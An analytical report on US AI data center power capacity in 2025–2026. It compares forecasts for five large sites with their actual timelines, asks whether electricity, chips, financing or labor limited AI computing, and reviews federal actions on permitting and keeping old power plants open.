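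IT power: 398 MW → 1,246 MW, or 3.1-fold

computing capacity: 300,000 → 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, or 4.9-fold

This equals annual growth of about 2.2-fold in power and 3-fold in computing. The growth in power is close to the 2.3-fold a year that EPRI calculated for the power needs of the largest training runs.

The two rates differ because computing capacity per watt rose about 1.4-fold a year. Part of this gain came from newer chips, and part from the change from Amazon's Trainium2 at New Carlisle to Nvidia's GPUs at Colossus 2.

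Figures in megawatts therefore understate how fast AI computing is growing. They also make a power shortage look more restrictive than it is, because a developer can get more computing from the same electricity by installing newer chips. But replacing chips that still work is expensive, so most of the gain comes from new buildings.

### Five forecasts and what happened

In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that five US sites would reach 1 GW of facility power during 2026. The table compares those forecasts with Epoch AI's later estimates, again using a ratio of 1.3. Fairwater Atlanta appeared in the forecast as Microsoft Fayetteville.

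| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Last estimate below 1 GW | First estimate above 1 GW | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 0.81 GW, February 9 | 1.18 GW, March 23 | about 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 0.64 GW, April 6 | 1.23 GW, June 15 | about 4 months |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 | 0.83 GW, June 14 | none planned | not reached |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | 0.88 GW, November 30 | 1.05 GW, April 2027 (forecast) | about 11 months |
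| Abilene | July 2026 | 0.80 GW, September 10 | 1.07 GW, November 1 | 3–4 months |

With a ratio of 1.2, Abilene would still be just short of 1 GW, but Epoch AI's estimate of 147 MW per building puts the finished site at almost 1.2 GW. A ratio of 1.2 or 1.4 would not change whether the other sites had reached 1 GW by December, although it would move the forecast date for Prometheus to July or January 2027. The dates for New Carlisle and Colossus 2 are when Epoch AI first judged the new capacity to be running, so the sites may have reached 1 GW some weeks earlier.

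Fairwater Atlanta missed the forecast mainly because Epoch AI had overestimated its size. The site was a borderline case in the forecast. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta* now gives the site's final IT power as 636 MW, which the site reached in June. Two more buildings are under construction there, but Epoch AI doesn't know whether Microsoft will use them.

Part of the apparent delay at Prometheus also comes from a change in what Epoch AI counted. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI stopped counting five ordinary data centers and one tent at the site in April 2026, after an industry expert said they were not used for the AI cluster. This cut the planned computing capacity in its count from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents. At the site's current ratio of IT power to computing capacity, the excluded 0.2 million would need about 175 MW. Under the old definition, Prometheus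 might therefore have reached 1 GW by the end of November, about six months late instead of eleven.

Together, the five sites were about three months late. If every forecast had been right, they would have had at least 5 GW of facility power by the end of July. They had about 4.3 GW then, and passed 5 GW around the start of November if Abilene's last buildings started on time. Some forecasts came true within the year. Epoch AI had expected Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and the site now has slightly more.

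These delays are measured against outside forecasts, which may have been too optimistic, so they don't show how much sooner the sites could have opened with more electricity. Epoch AI's notes on each site give some idea of what was unfinished:

- **Prometheus.** Twelve tents in the northern part of the site looked complete in August, but they were still waiting for on-site gas plants. This is the clearest case of finished buildings without power. In the southern part, infrared video from August 31 showed four of six tents running and about 69% of their power plant's capacity in use, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*.
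- **Abilene.** The substation looked complete in late July, while workers were still fitting out the last four buildings. Construction or equipment was probably the later of the two.
- **New Carlisle.** In February, Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* noted that several backup generators for the next five buildings looked incomplete. This was missing equipment on the site and says little about the grid.
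- **Colossus 2.** Cooling equipment, batteries and turbines all arrived in stages alongside the chips, so satellite images cannot show which of them held up the rest.

Later phases may be delayed longer. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to start its first phase in March 2026 and finish in September 2027. The first phase was running by mid-April, a few weeks late, but Epoch AI now expects the site to finish in the second quarter of 2028. It would then be the largest site in Epoch AI's data, with a planned 2,263 MW of IT power.

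Epoch AI can also be slow to record new capacity. Its *AI data centers updates* shows that it added the two Abilene buildings on October 28, although Oracle had announced them on September 10. On any given day, its list may therefore include some buildings that have not started running and omit others that have.

### Data centers across the country

The five sites are a small part of US data center demand, most of which is unrelated to training the strongest AI models. S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) reports estimates from its research group 451 Research of the grid power supplied to large cloud companies' own data centers, leased data centers and cryptocurrency mines. That power rose by about 13 GW, or 25%, in 2025 to 64.4 GW. The group had forecast 58 GW in June 2025, so demand grew faster than expected even though many developers complained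 that year that they could not get power.

The 64.4 GW is almost three times the average of 22 GW that Smith and colleagues estimated for 2024, probably because 451 Research counts the power data centers would need at full load. Doubling the 22 GW, in line with Smith and colleagues' assumption about unused connection capacity, and adding 25% for growth gives 55 GW. Cryptocurrency mines could account for some of the remaining 9.4 GW.

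451 Research expected strong growth in 2026, even in the most crowded markets. The last column of the table is calculated from its forecasts and growth rates.

| State | Forecast for 2026 (GW) | Growth in 2026 | Increase (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia | 16.6 | 27.7% | 3.6 |
| Texas | 13.5 | 35.9% | 3.6 |
| Ohio | 5.3 | over 50% | over 1.7 |
| Georgia | 4.1 | 34.7% | 1.1 |
| Iowa | 3.5 | over 50% | over 1.1 |
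| Indiana | 1.6 | over 100% | over 0.8 |

These six states alone would add about 12 GW. Virginia has the longest reported waits for new connections, but its forecast increase is as large as that of Texas. A data center that opens in 2026 usually requested its connection years earlier, so today's long waits will mainly affect totals for later years. The figures were forecasts from the spring, and some of the growth may have come later than 451 Research expected.

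### Where the "30 to 50%" figure came from

In 2026, many news outlets reported that up to half of the year's data centers would be late. The figure comes from a February 24 report by the research firm Sightline Climate. In a later press release, Sightline Climate (2026) describes it as the share of global data center capacity planned for 2026 that was unlikely to open before the end of the year. It was a prediction, not a count of projects already delayed.

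Sightline had tracked 777 data centers larger than 50 MW announced since 2024. About 140 of them, with at least 16 GW of capacity, were due to open in 2026. Only about 5 GW was under construction, and the other 11 GW had only been announced. Construction typically takes 12–18 months, so most of the 11 GW looked unlikely to open on time.

Taken literally, that would put 69% of the capacity at risk, so Sightline must have expected some of it to open anyway. Of 110 projects due in 2025, 26% were delayed and another 10% quietly changed their target dates, according to Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026). The total of 36% is near the lower end of Sightline's range for 2026.

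The 30–50% figure changed meaning as it spread. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026), published the same day as the report, applied it to projects instead of capacity. An April 1 Bloomberg article used Sightline's data for the United States alone. As Futurism (2026) summarized it, 12 GW was due to open there in 2026, only a third of it was under construction, and about half of the data centers would be delayed or cancelled. TechSpot (2026) applied the 30–50% to US AI data centers but cited the global count of 140 projects and 16 GW.

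Adding "cancelled" was especially misleading because Sightline had found only nine cancelled projects in its whole database, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). The same article quotes Sightline analyst Olivia Wang, who expected 2026 to beat the previous year's record for new capacity. If half of the 16 GW were late, 8 GW would still open, more than the nearly 6 GW that opened in 2025.

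Sightline attributed the delays to power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition, but the published summaries don't break the delays down by cause, so the figure doesn't measure a shortage of electricity. Latitude Media's *Up to half of the world's data centers may be delayed* (2026) reports that a quarter of the 140 projects had not disclosed how they would get their power, and that delays were most pronounced among smaller and newer developers. Wang also blamed labor shortages and called local opposition a real cause of lost projects. In one case, developers dropped a $1 billion data center in Michigan after months of protest over water, electricity and secrecy. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, estimates that opposition blocked or delayed at least $156 billion of US projects in 2025, according to S&P Global.

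### How good is Sightline's count?

The strongest criticism comes from SemiAnalysis, which sells a competing data center forecast. In *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026) argue that Sightline's list is mostly large, publicly announced projects, many of which were never likely to open in 2026. They write that the two biggest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW of their own data centers under construction in the US.

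Other figures also suggest that Sightline's count was too low. The five largest AI sites added about 2.7 GW of IT power, or 3.5 GW of facility power, between mid-January and early December. If all of that had been in Sightline's 5 GW, only 1.5 GW would have been under construction everywhere else in the world. Sightline may have excluded some of these sites because their owners announced them before 2024. Its 2025 total of nearly 6 GW worldwide is less than half the 13 GW increase that 451 Research estimated for the United States, though the two firms count different types of data centers.

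SemiAnalysis's evidence that 2026 was on schedule is weaker than it sounds. Between December 2025 and June 2026, its forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 changed by only about 1% for data centers that the largest cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5% for leased ones. This stability shows that there were few surprises, but the forecast already allowed for expected delays. A year-end total also wouldn't show delays within the year, such as those at New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene, which all reached 1 GW months later than Epoch AI had forecast.

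The delays that Knuhtsen and colleagues describe had several causes. In New Jersey, the developer DataOne planned to have 100 MW ready for the cloud company Nebius by the end of 2025, but had only about 25 MW running in mid-December. Suppliers delivered equipment late, and installing the electrical and cooling systems took much longer than building the shell of the data center. Core Scientific's site in Denton, Texas, fell behind because of permits, bad weather and design changes for a new generation of Nvidia chips. Neither delay was primarily due to a lack of electricity.

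Project Jupiter in New Mexico, where the gas pipeline is delayed, is a much clearer case of power delaying a site, though the length of the delay is uncertain. On June 10, Oracle told investors that it would deliver the site to its customer in the first half of 2027. On June 18, Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis wrote that the first power would not arrive until 2029. Holbrook and colleagues, also at SemiAnalysis, later estimated that the first gas would arrive in spring 2027.

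## Was electricity scarcer than chips, money or construction capacity?

For Microsoft in late 2025, finished buildings with electricity were scarcer than chips. By early 2026, chip supply probably limited total US AI computing capacity more than electricity did, although individual sites were still delayed by waiting for power. Nobody has published the number of AI chips in storage because there was nowhere to run them, which would settle the question.

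### The case that electricity was the limit

The best-known evidence comes from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, on a podcast with OpenAI's Sam Altman in late 2025. Nadella warned that a company without enough sites near power could have "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", and said Microsoft had this problem at the time. TechRadar's *You may actually have a bunch of chips sitting in inventory* reports the warning as a statement that Microsoft had such chips. That is a fair reading of the two remarks together, but Nadella did not say how many chips were waiting or for how long.

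Nadella's explanation was "I don't have warm shells to plug into." A warm shell is a data center building ready for servers. He also mentioned "the ability to get the builds done fast enough close to power", so he was complaining about construction as well as electricity. Microsoft was short of powered buildings, but his remarks don't show whether the buildings or the power took longer to get.

Nadella had something to gain from this explanation. Investors would rather hear that a cloud business is short of buildings than short of customers, and Microsoft benefits if utilities connect its sites faster. But admitting to idle chips, which lose value every month, was also embarrassing, and that makes the explanation more believable.

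In 2025, CSIS made the same claim about the largest cloud companies in general, writing that "hyperscalers cannot access enough electricity supply to power their existing stocks of chips." It gave no figure for those stocks. Its main example of how much developers valued early power was xAI renting generators in Memphis. CSIS took its forecasts of data center growth from SemiAnalysis, so the two are not independent sources on future demand.

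Other companies had a clearer interest in warning about power. TechRadar reports that OpenAI, which would be one of the largest users of new generating capacity, urged the US government to commit to adding 100 GW a year. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, cited power supply when he predicted that China would win the AI race, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia sells more chips when its customers have somewhere to run them. Fortune (2025) cites a Goldman Sachs warning that the grid could severely limit the industry's growth, and the technology analyst Rui Ma's report that people at Chinese AI hubs regard energy as a "solved problem". That comparison concerns how easily each country can add power, and is little evidence of how much American computing was already waiting for it.

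SemiAnalysis makes the most detailed case. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues calculate each region's headroom, meaning the capacity it has left for new customers:

headroom = dependable generating capacity − peak demand − required reserves

They estimate that US headroom was close to zero in mid-2026 and will turn negative by 2027. They expect developers to add less than 10 GW of gas plants to the grid in each of those years. They also say utilities commonly delay power they have promised to developers. A utility might promise 500 MW for 2027, then move the date to 2029 because transformers or circuit breakers will arrive late. The utility often pays no penalty.

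Most of this concerns the years after 2026. The same report forecasts that US data center capacity will grow by 21 GW in 2026, and it says developers overcame the shortage of large turbines far more easily than many had feared. Dylan Patel, SemiAnalysis's chief executive and a co-author of the report, was not very worried about power overall. In *Dylan Patel*, a podcast interview from March 2026, he expected various kinds of on-site generation to supply hundreds of gigawatts, and chips to be the main limit through 2030. The two positions are compatible because SemiAnalysis thinks that the grid is running out of capacity and that developers can build around it at a higher cost.

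### Epoch AI's opposing case

In its December 2025 essay, Epoch AI argues that the US can meet AI's demand for power through 2030 because developers can afford expensive sources. It expects American AI data centers to need 30–80 GW by 2030, but tests its argument against 100 GW, about 10% of the country's peak capacity. Adding that much in four to five years would mean growth of 2–3% a year, which the US last saw around the 1980s.

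| Source | Starting figure | What it could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Gas | Over 200 GW of turbines made worldwide by 2030 | Many tens of GW |
| Solar | 200 GW built over five years at the 2024 rate | About 40 GW |
| Flexible demand | 76 GW if data centers cut annual use by 0.25%, 126 GW at 1% | Tens of GW, possibly over 100 |
| Geothermal | Hundreds of MW by 2028 | Up to 40 GW, but not until 2035 |

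The gas figure needs the most adjustment. Epoch AI adds up the production plans of GE Vernova and Siemens Energy, which sell to the whole world. From 2026 to 2030, those plans come to about 112 GW and 134 GW. Epoch AI puts the US share of the two companies' revenue at about 40% and 20%, and counts 80% of gas capacity as dependable at peak times:

(112 GW × 0.4 + 134 GW × 0.2) × 0.8 ≈ 57 GW

The US share of Siemens Energy's orders has since risen to about 41% across all its divisions, which would raise the result to about 80 GW. Mitsubishi Heavy and smaller manufacturers would add more. But many turbines shipped in 2029 and 2030 would start up after 2030.

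The 57 GW of gas and 40 GW of solar add up to 97 GW, almost exactly what Epoch AI's high case requires. But AI would have to receive nearly all of it, and other customers also need new supply. According to CSIS, utilities must replace a retiring plant before they can serve new demand. In 2023, forecasters still expected 70–100 GW of coal plants to close by 2035, but owners have since delayed many closures, which leaves more of the new capacity for data centers. Even so, Epoch AI's total probably depends on flexible demand, its least tested source.

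The argument that AI companies could afford higher electricity prices is stronger. Patel estimates that running an Nvidia H100 costs about $1.40 an hour over five years, including the chip, the building and the electricity. Doubling the price of electricity would raise that to about $1.50. Some AI companies were paying up to $2.40 an hour to rent H100s in early 2026, so they could easily have paid the extra 10 cents.

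The essay is more convincing about 2030 than about 2026, however, because higher prices take time to increase supply. If ten developers bid for the only available transformer, the price rises and nine of them still wait. Over several years, high prices lead manufacturers to expand and new ones to enter the market. By September 2026, 22 manufacturers had large orders for off-grid power equipment, but the on-site plants already running could support only about 3 GW of IT power by the end of the year.

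Later evidence also weakens two of Epoch AI's assumptions. Epoch AI counts solar at a fifth of its rated capacity, but Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that planners in some congested parts of Texas now count additional solar at almost nothing. They are also cautious about flexible demand in the near term, because of commercial and regulatory obstacles. In their example, a utility slips from 2027 to 2029, a far longer delay than the "months — but not years" that Epoch AI expected. But a two-year delay at one site can mean a short delay nationally if the developer uses its chips elsewhere.

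Epoch AI's argument is weakest for very large single sites. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* reports that Epoch AI has also warned that companies can probably get the chips and money for larger AI supercomputers but may lack the power. In its essay, Epoch AI accepts that one training run might need 4–16 GW by 2030 if past trends continue, and expects developers to split such runs across sites if necessary. Works in Progress also argues that the problem is delivering power to sites, not total supply.

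### Chips and memory

An AI chip consists of a processor and stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a very fast memory placed beside the processor. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the processors, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. Other factory lines join the parts in a step called advanced packaging.

Chip packaging was the main bottleneck a few years ago, followed by power and data centers. By March 2026, Patel saw the limit moving back to chips, because a chip factory takes two to three years to build, while a data center can take less than one. Amazon has built some in eight months. Packaging is also much simpler than making the chips themselves, so manufacturers could expand it faster.

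Google's experience in late 2025 is the best evidence of a chip shortage. When demand for its AI products jumped, Google asked TSMC to make more TPUs, Google's own AI chips. TSMC had sold nearly all its capacity and could raise Google's 2026 supply by perhaps 5–10%, so Google had to fill some data centers with Nvidia GPUs, although TPUs suit it better. Patel pieced this story together from supply-chain data and calls it partly his own narrative. If it is right, Google was short of its preferred chips at about the time that Microsoft was short of powered buildings, so more electricity would have helped Microsoft immediately but Google much less.

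The memory shortage goes back to 2023, when memory makers were losing money. They built almost no new factories for several years, so they had no room for more machines when AI demand rose. In March 2026, Patel expected no significant new factory space until late 2027 or 2028. AI companies were getting more memory mainly by outbidding other buyers. Patel estimated that memory prices had roughly tripled and that smartphone sales could fall from 1.1 billion to 800 million in 2026. He put memory at about 30% of the $600 billion that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest that year.

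Patel also calculates how much factory output a gigawatt of computing requires. For 1 GW of Nvidia's Rubin chips, manufacturers need about 55,000 wafers (the silicon discs that they cut into chips) of the most advanced processors, 6,000 of an older type and 170,000 of memory. Machines that print patterns with extreme ultraviolet light must expose these wafers about 2 million times in total. Each machine handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time:

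2,000,000 ÷ (75 × 8,760 × 0.9) ≈ 3.4 machines working for a year

Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. It could produce about 70 in 2026 and, in Patel's view, little more than 100 a year by 2030. He expects the supply of machines to become the main limit around 2028. In 2026 and 2027, factory space for the machines is the tighter limit.

Rental prices and contracts for H100s suggest that new chips were hard to get. H100s cost more to rent in early 2026 than before, and customers signed new contracts of two to three years for them, even though newer chips do far more computing per watt. If power had been scarce and new chips plentiful, owners would have had a strong reason to replace H100s with newer chips in the same buildings. This evidence is not conclusive, because many older buildings lack the liquid cooling that newer chips need, which could also have kept owners from replacing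 their H100s.

SemiAnalysis profits from interest in either shortage, but its account matches what market analysts told Smith and colleagues about silicon dies. Patel's figures are from March, and some are forecasts, so they are better evidence for early 2026 than for the end of the year.

### Money

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case. In November 2025, when its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure. Epoch AI found almost that much debt linked to the plan:

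- Investors committed $34.5 billion for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU systems. A company created for the purpose buys the systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
- Other investors lent about $15.2 billion to build five data centers with a combined 1.43 GW of IT power, which the cloud company Fluidstack will rent for Anthropic's use.

Anthropic relied partly on other companies' credit to obtain this money. Broadcom, which benefits from sales of TPU systems, promised to cover part of any losses on $30 billion of the first loan. Google gave similar support for Fluidstack's rent. Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the debt that Broadcom supports, but demanded 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it does not. Investors in the unsupported debt would also be repaid after the others in a default, so Broadcom's promise explains only part of the difference in rates.

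Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the near-term limit on the leading developers. The case supports this for Anthropic, though suppliers may be less willing to guarantee a weaker company's debts. Lenders release the money for the chips in about 16 stages, as the chips arrive, so the amount committed does not show how many chips were running in 2026.

Money limited OpenAI for part of 2025. Patel says that suppliers refused to sign new contracts with it for about four months because they doubted it could pay. They changed their minds after it raised $110 billion. Patel also says that Anthropic deliberately ordered less computing than it might need, to avoid bankruptcy if its revenue disappointed. When revenue grew much faster than expected, it had to pay more for capacity at short notice. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that Anthropic's customers faced usage limits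 and outages by April 2026. This shortage began with the company's decision about how much to order, though such a shortage can look like a lack of power or chips.

### Workers and building time

Construction of the 1.2 GW Stargate Abilene site employed about 5,000 people at its peak. At that ratio, building 21 GW at once would take almost 90,000 workers, and many more would be working on sites due to open later. Patel calls labor a "humongous constraint" and expects electricians' wages to double or triple again. He thinks developers will respond by ordering large sections from Asian factories with the racks, power equipment and cooling already connected.

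Labor and power shortages are hard to separate because electricians install both the substation and the equipment inside the building. The causes of individual delays are more informative. Among six late projects with a fairly clear cause, only Meta's Prometheus and Oracle's Project Jupiter were mainly waiting for power. The other four mainly lacked on-site equipment, construction work or permits. Six projects, all at well-known sites, are too few to represent the country, but they show that an extra gigawatt on the grid would have left several large delays unchanged.

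### Did chip sales outrun new power capacity?

If manufacturers sold chips faster than developers added powered buildings, unused chips should have piled up. The following figures allow a rough comparison of chip sales and power capacity for the US in 2026. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the power capacity of the world's AI data centers at about 30 GW in the last quarter of 2025, and says AI hardware becomes about 40% more energy-efficient each year. Chip sales raised the world's total AI computing capacity 2.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Patel estimates that over 70% of AI data centers are in the US.

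| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in power needed | 2.6 ÷ 1.4 | 1.86-fold |
| World total at the end of 2026 | 30 GW × 1.86 | about 56 GW |
| Added in 2026 | 56 − 30 GW | about 26 GW |
| US share | 26 GW × 0.7 | about 18 GW |

Patel expected the US to add about 20 GW of IT power in 2026, or 26 GW of facility power. That would be at least as much as the 18 GW that the new AI chips would need, though some of the new capacity will house other equipment. The same calculation, working backward from 30 GW, gives about 10 GW of new US demand from AI chips in 2025. Grid power supplied to all US data centers rose by 13 GW that year, according to 451 Research.

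Neither comparison shows a large surplus of chips, but the method could not detect a small one. If the US share were anywhere from 60% to 80%, instead of 70%, the result for 2026 would range from 15 to 21 GW. The growth rate also covers a 12-month period that matches neither calendar year.

Even a reliably measured surplus of chips would not prove a shortage of electricity. Some chips are always in transit, under test or in storage as spares, and others replace older chips without needing a new building. Patel says that some cloud companies take six months to put new GPUs into service, and that about 15% of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs need removal or repair after installation. A surplus of power capacity would not rule out a shortage either, because the capacity might be in the wrong place or already committed to ordinary data centers.

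### Applying the tests for 2025 and 2026

The only 2025 evidence that chips were waiting for power is Nadella's remark and a similar claim from CSIS, neither of which includes a number. The evidence for 2026 is mixed. Patel said in March that cloud companies had already sold all the Blackwell capacity due to come online that quarter, but several were behind on promised deliveries because of data center delays. Some chips must have waited, but he did not say how many, or how often electricity was the reason.

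Finished buildings without power are easier to identify, and Prometheus is the best example. The tents there that are waiting for gas plants account for about 205 MW of IT power, less than 5% of the capacity of the five largest US sites. The evidence for 2025 is weaker because Nadella didn't distinguish unpowered buildings from unfinished ones in his remark.

Developers paid extra for early power in both 2025 and 2026. The main example in 2025 was xAI's rented turbines. By autumn 2026, developers had 4.9 GW of on-site plants running, and Patel reports that Google was paying deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029. These payments show that developers found grid power slow or unreliable. But the on-site plants could support 3 GW of IT power, so even if all of it had started in 2026, the grid would still have supplied at least 17 GW of the 20 GW added that year.

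Developers also moved to places where they could get power. CSIS cites a SemiAnalysis projection that data center capacity will more than double in 29 states. Louisiana and Mississippi had none of this capacity before they attracted multi-gigawatt projects. Virginia's capacity kept growing despite long waits for power, because many customers want to be near the state's fiber-optic networks. The move to new states shows that power was short in some regions, but it may have reduced computing capacity only slightly.

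None of these signs is enough to show that electricity was binding for the country as a whole. The most that extra electricity could have added at once was the stock of chips waiting in otherwise finished buildings. If chips needing 18 GW reach the US over a year, each month of average delay leaves about 1.5 GW of them idle:

18 GW ÷ 12 months = 1.5 GW

A three-month delay across the whole industry would idle about 4.5 GW of capacity, a large loss. Ending the delay would add that capacity once, and growth would then return to the pace of chip production. Late power and scarce chips can both reduce the amount of computing in use. But the three-month delay at the five largest sites is not a reliable guide to the industry average.

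The most likely limit for each group is shown below.

| Group | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest cloud companies | Powered buildings at Microsoft; chips at Google late in the year | Mostly chips and memory, with power delays at some sites |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Money at OpenAI; cautious ordering at Anthropic | Available computing of any kind |
| Smaller cloud companies | Probably money | Too little evidence |

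The evidence is strongest for the first row, although most of it concerns two companies. The second row affects the national total less than one might expect, because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Epoch AI estimates that even OpenAI, which had much more than Anthropic, had only about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year. By May 2026, demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, so these companies could have used almost any additional computing on offer. Since they rent much of their computing, they often can't tell whether their suppliers are short of chips, buildings or power.

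### Smaller developers

*Speed-to-Power: An Energy Policy Agenda for a Thriving AI Market* (Perault, 2025), published by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that the largest companies can sign long-term power contracts at favorable rates, while startups face higher costs and long waits. Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups and wants policies that help them, so this is partly an argument on behalf of its own companies.

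Executives from the cloud companies Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda discussed capital on a panel organized by The Information, which presented it as the main bottleneck. Its article cites an estimate by Nvidia's Huang that 1 GW of capacity can cost up to $50 billion. Few smaller firms can borrow that much, but companies that depend on outside money also have a reason to emphasize how much they need.

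Shortages of electricity and money overlap because utilities increasingly want financial guarantees before they build. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues report that the data center company Switch arranged a multi-billion-dollar credit facility in 2026 to back such guarantees. A developer without that kind of credit may be unable to reserve power even where the grid has spare capacity, and more generating capacity would not solve its problem.

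Some smaller developers, by contrast, had power but needed a tenant that lenders would trust to pay. TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8 controlled sites with power connections, and all three are building data centers for Anthropic's use. Lenders financed these projects once Fluidstack and Google backed the rent payments.

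## What did the White House, the Energy Department and the EPA do about power?

By mid-2025, AI developers had told the federal government what they wanted. One of the most detailed lists is Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025), a report from July of that year. Anthropic estimated that the US AI industry would need at least 50 GW of electric capacity by 2028, including 20–25 GW to train the strongest models. It expected to use a 2 GW data center for a single training run in 2027 and a 5 GW one in 2028. Forecasts of AI's power needs varied widely, and Anthropic stood to gain from faster construction. Its main requests needed no new laws:

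- Lease land owned by the Defense and Energy departments to data center developers, who could then avoid state and local zoning.
- Shorten environmental reviews, for example by reviewing the effects of data centers as a group.
- Use the Energy Department's power to join transmission projects as a partner, which can bypass lengthy state reviews.
- Help utilities connect large sites faster, and require some connections if national security depends on them.
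- Offer loans to makers of turbines and grid equipment, and keep reserves of these products.

Anthropic expected infrastructure to start seriously limiting American AI around 2028. It also estimated that a gigawatt site could take up to two years to build after getting its approvals, so a site opening in 2028 would need them by 2026. By that estimate, permits the government sped up in late 2025 would mostly help sites opening in 2027 or later.

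### Federal land, permits and transmission

On January 14, 2025, six days before he left office, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on AI infrastructure. It directed the Defense and Energy departments to each look for at least three federal sites that private companies could lease for large AI data centers. The companies would pay for construction and bring new clean power. The order relied on the departments' existing authority to lease land and set a target of having the sites running by the end of 2027.

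President Trump declared a national energy emergency on January 20, his first day in office. On April 8, he used the emergency to justify a second order, which aimed to keep old power plants open. It told the Energy Department (DOE) to identify critical plants in regions at risk of shortages and to stop any plant above 50 MW from leaving the grid.

On July 23, Trump revoked Biden's order and signed Executive Order 14318 on data center permitting. The new order covers AI data centers that add more than 100 MW of demand, along with the power plants and lines that serve them. Agencies had to look for ways to exempt these projects from full environmental reviews, and the departments that manage federal land had to offer sites. The next day, the Energy Department named four of its own sites, in Idaho, Kentucky, South Carolina and Tennessee. It still aimed to start operations there at the end of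 2027, so these sites were unlikely to add computing in 2026.

The July order could do little for data centers on private land, including all the largest ones now running. A president cannot waive state and local zoning there, and Anthropic described such zoning as one of the most common reasons that energy projects fail. Federal reviews matter more for long transmission lines and gas pipelines that cross federal land.

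Trump published his AI Action Plan on the same day as the order. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) summarizes the plan's energy goals as faster permits, a larger and more modern grid, and more generating capacity. The plan has no legal force, so any effect on electricity supply depended on what agencies did afterward.

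As one follow-up, the Energy Department began its Speed to Power program in September 2025. It first asked utilities, developers and states which large transmission and generation projects could move quickly with federal help. High-voltage lines take years to build, so one that started with this request could hardly have carried power by the end of 2026.

In October 2025, the Energy Department guaranteed $1.6 billion of borrowing by a subsidiary of the utility company American Electric Power (AEP), using a loan program that Congress created in 2005. The money is for rebuilding about 5,000 miles of power lines in five states, mostly along existing routes, which can add capacity without the long search for a new route. But AEP is a large company that can borrow without a guarantee, so the main benefit was probably lower interest costs. It is hard to say how many months the guarantee saved.

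In a reorganization a month later, the department created an office called Energy Dominance Financing and effectively eliminated its Grid Deployment Office, which had run many of its transmission programs, according to Power Magazine's *Winter Reliability Concerns Spur Fresh DOE Intervention for PJM, MISO* (2025). The department's most direct attempt to speed up data center connections was the proposal it sent to FERC in October 2025, which only FERC could put into effect.

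### How emergency orders keep old plants open

The Energy Department's strongest power over electricity supply is Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. It lets the energy secretary order a plant to run in an emergency, such as a sudden rise in demand or a shortage of generating capacity, without holding a hearing first. If an order conflicts with environmental law, it can last only 90 days, but the department can renew it without limit. The law also protects companies from penalties if complying with an order causes them to break environmental rules.

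Earlier administrations used this authority for short crises such as hurricanes and heat waves. According to National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*, the Energy Department issued 21 such orders between 1977 and 2024, and 61 in the next two years. Some of the recent orders lasted only a few days. The more controversial ones kept plants open after their owners had planned to close them.

The first of these orders concerned J.H. Campbell, a coal plant in Michigan. Its main owner, Consumers Energy, planned to close it on May 31, 2025, with the approval of state regulators and the regional grid operator, MISO. On May 23, the department ordered MISO and Consumers Energy to keep it available for 90 days. MISO decides when Campbell runs, and is supposed to use it only when its power is economical or the emergency requires it. Consumers Energy can ask FERC to let it recover its losses from electricity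 customers. The department has renewed the order every time it was about to expire.

A week after the first Campbell order, the department issued another for two gas- or oil-burning units at Eddystone, near Philadelphia. It added four coal plants around the end of 2025 and a fifth in June 2026. The table combines the department's orders with plant data from Utility Dive, which calculated each plant's output as a share of its maximum.

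| Plant | State | Capacity (MW) | Kept open since | Use under the orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campbell | Michigan | 1,420 | June 2025 | 46%, to March 2026 |
| Schahfer 17 and 18 | Indiana | 847 | January 2026 | 17%, to March 2026 |
| Eddystone 3 and 4 | Pennsylvania | 760 | June 2025 | 0.5%, to December 2025 |
| Centralia 2 | Washington | 730 | January 2026 | None, to late April 2026 |
| Stanton 1 | Florida | 465 | June 2026 | No figure |
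| Craig 1 | Colorado | 446 | January 2026 | Two weeks in April 2026 |
| Culley 2 | Indiana | 104 | January 2026 | 14%, to March 2026 |
| Total | | 4,772 | | |

The total of about 4.8 GW assumes that the department renewed the Eddystone and Stanton orders, which were due to expire on November 20 and 30. For Eddystone, the table uses the 380 MW per unit given in the August order from DOE (2026), while Utility Dive gives 380 MW for both units together. Power Magazine's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders* (2026) put the total at about 4.4 GW in April, before the department added Stanton.

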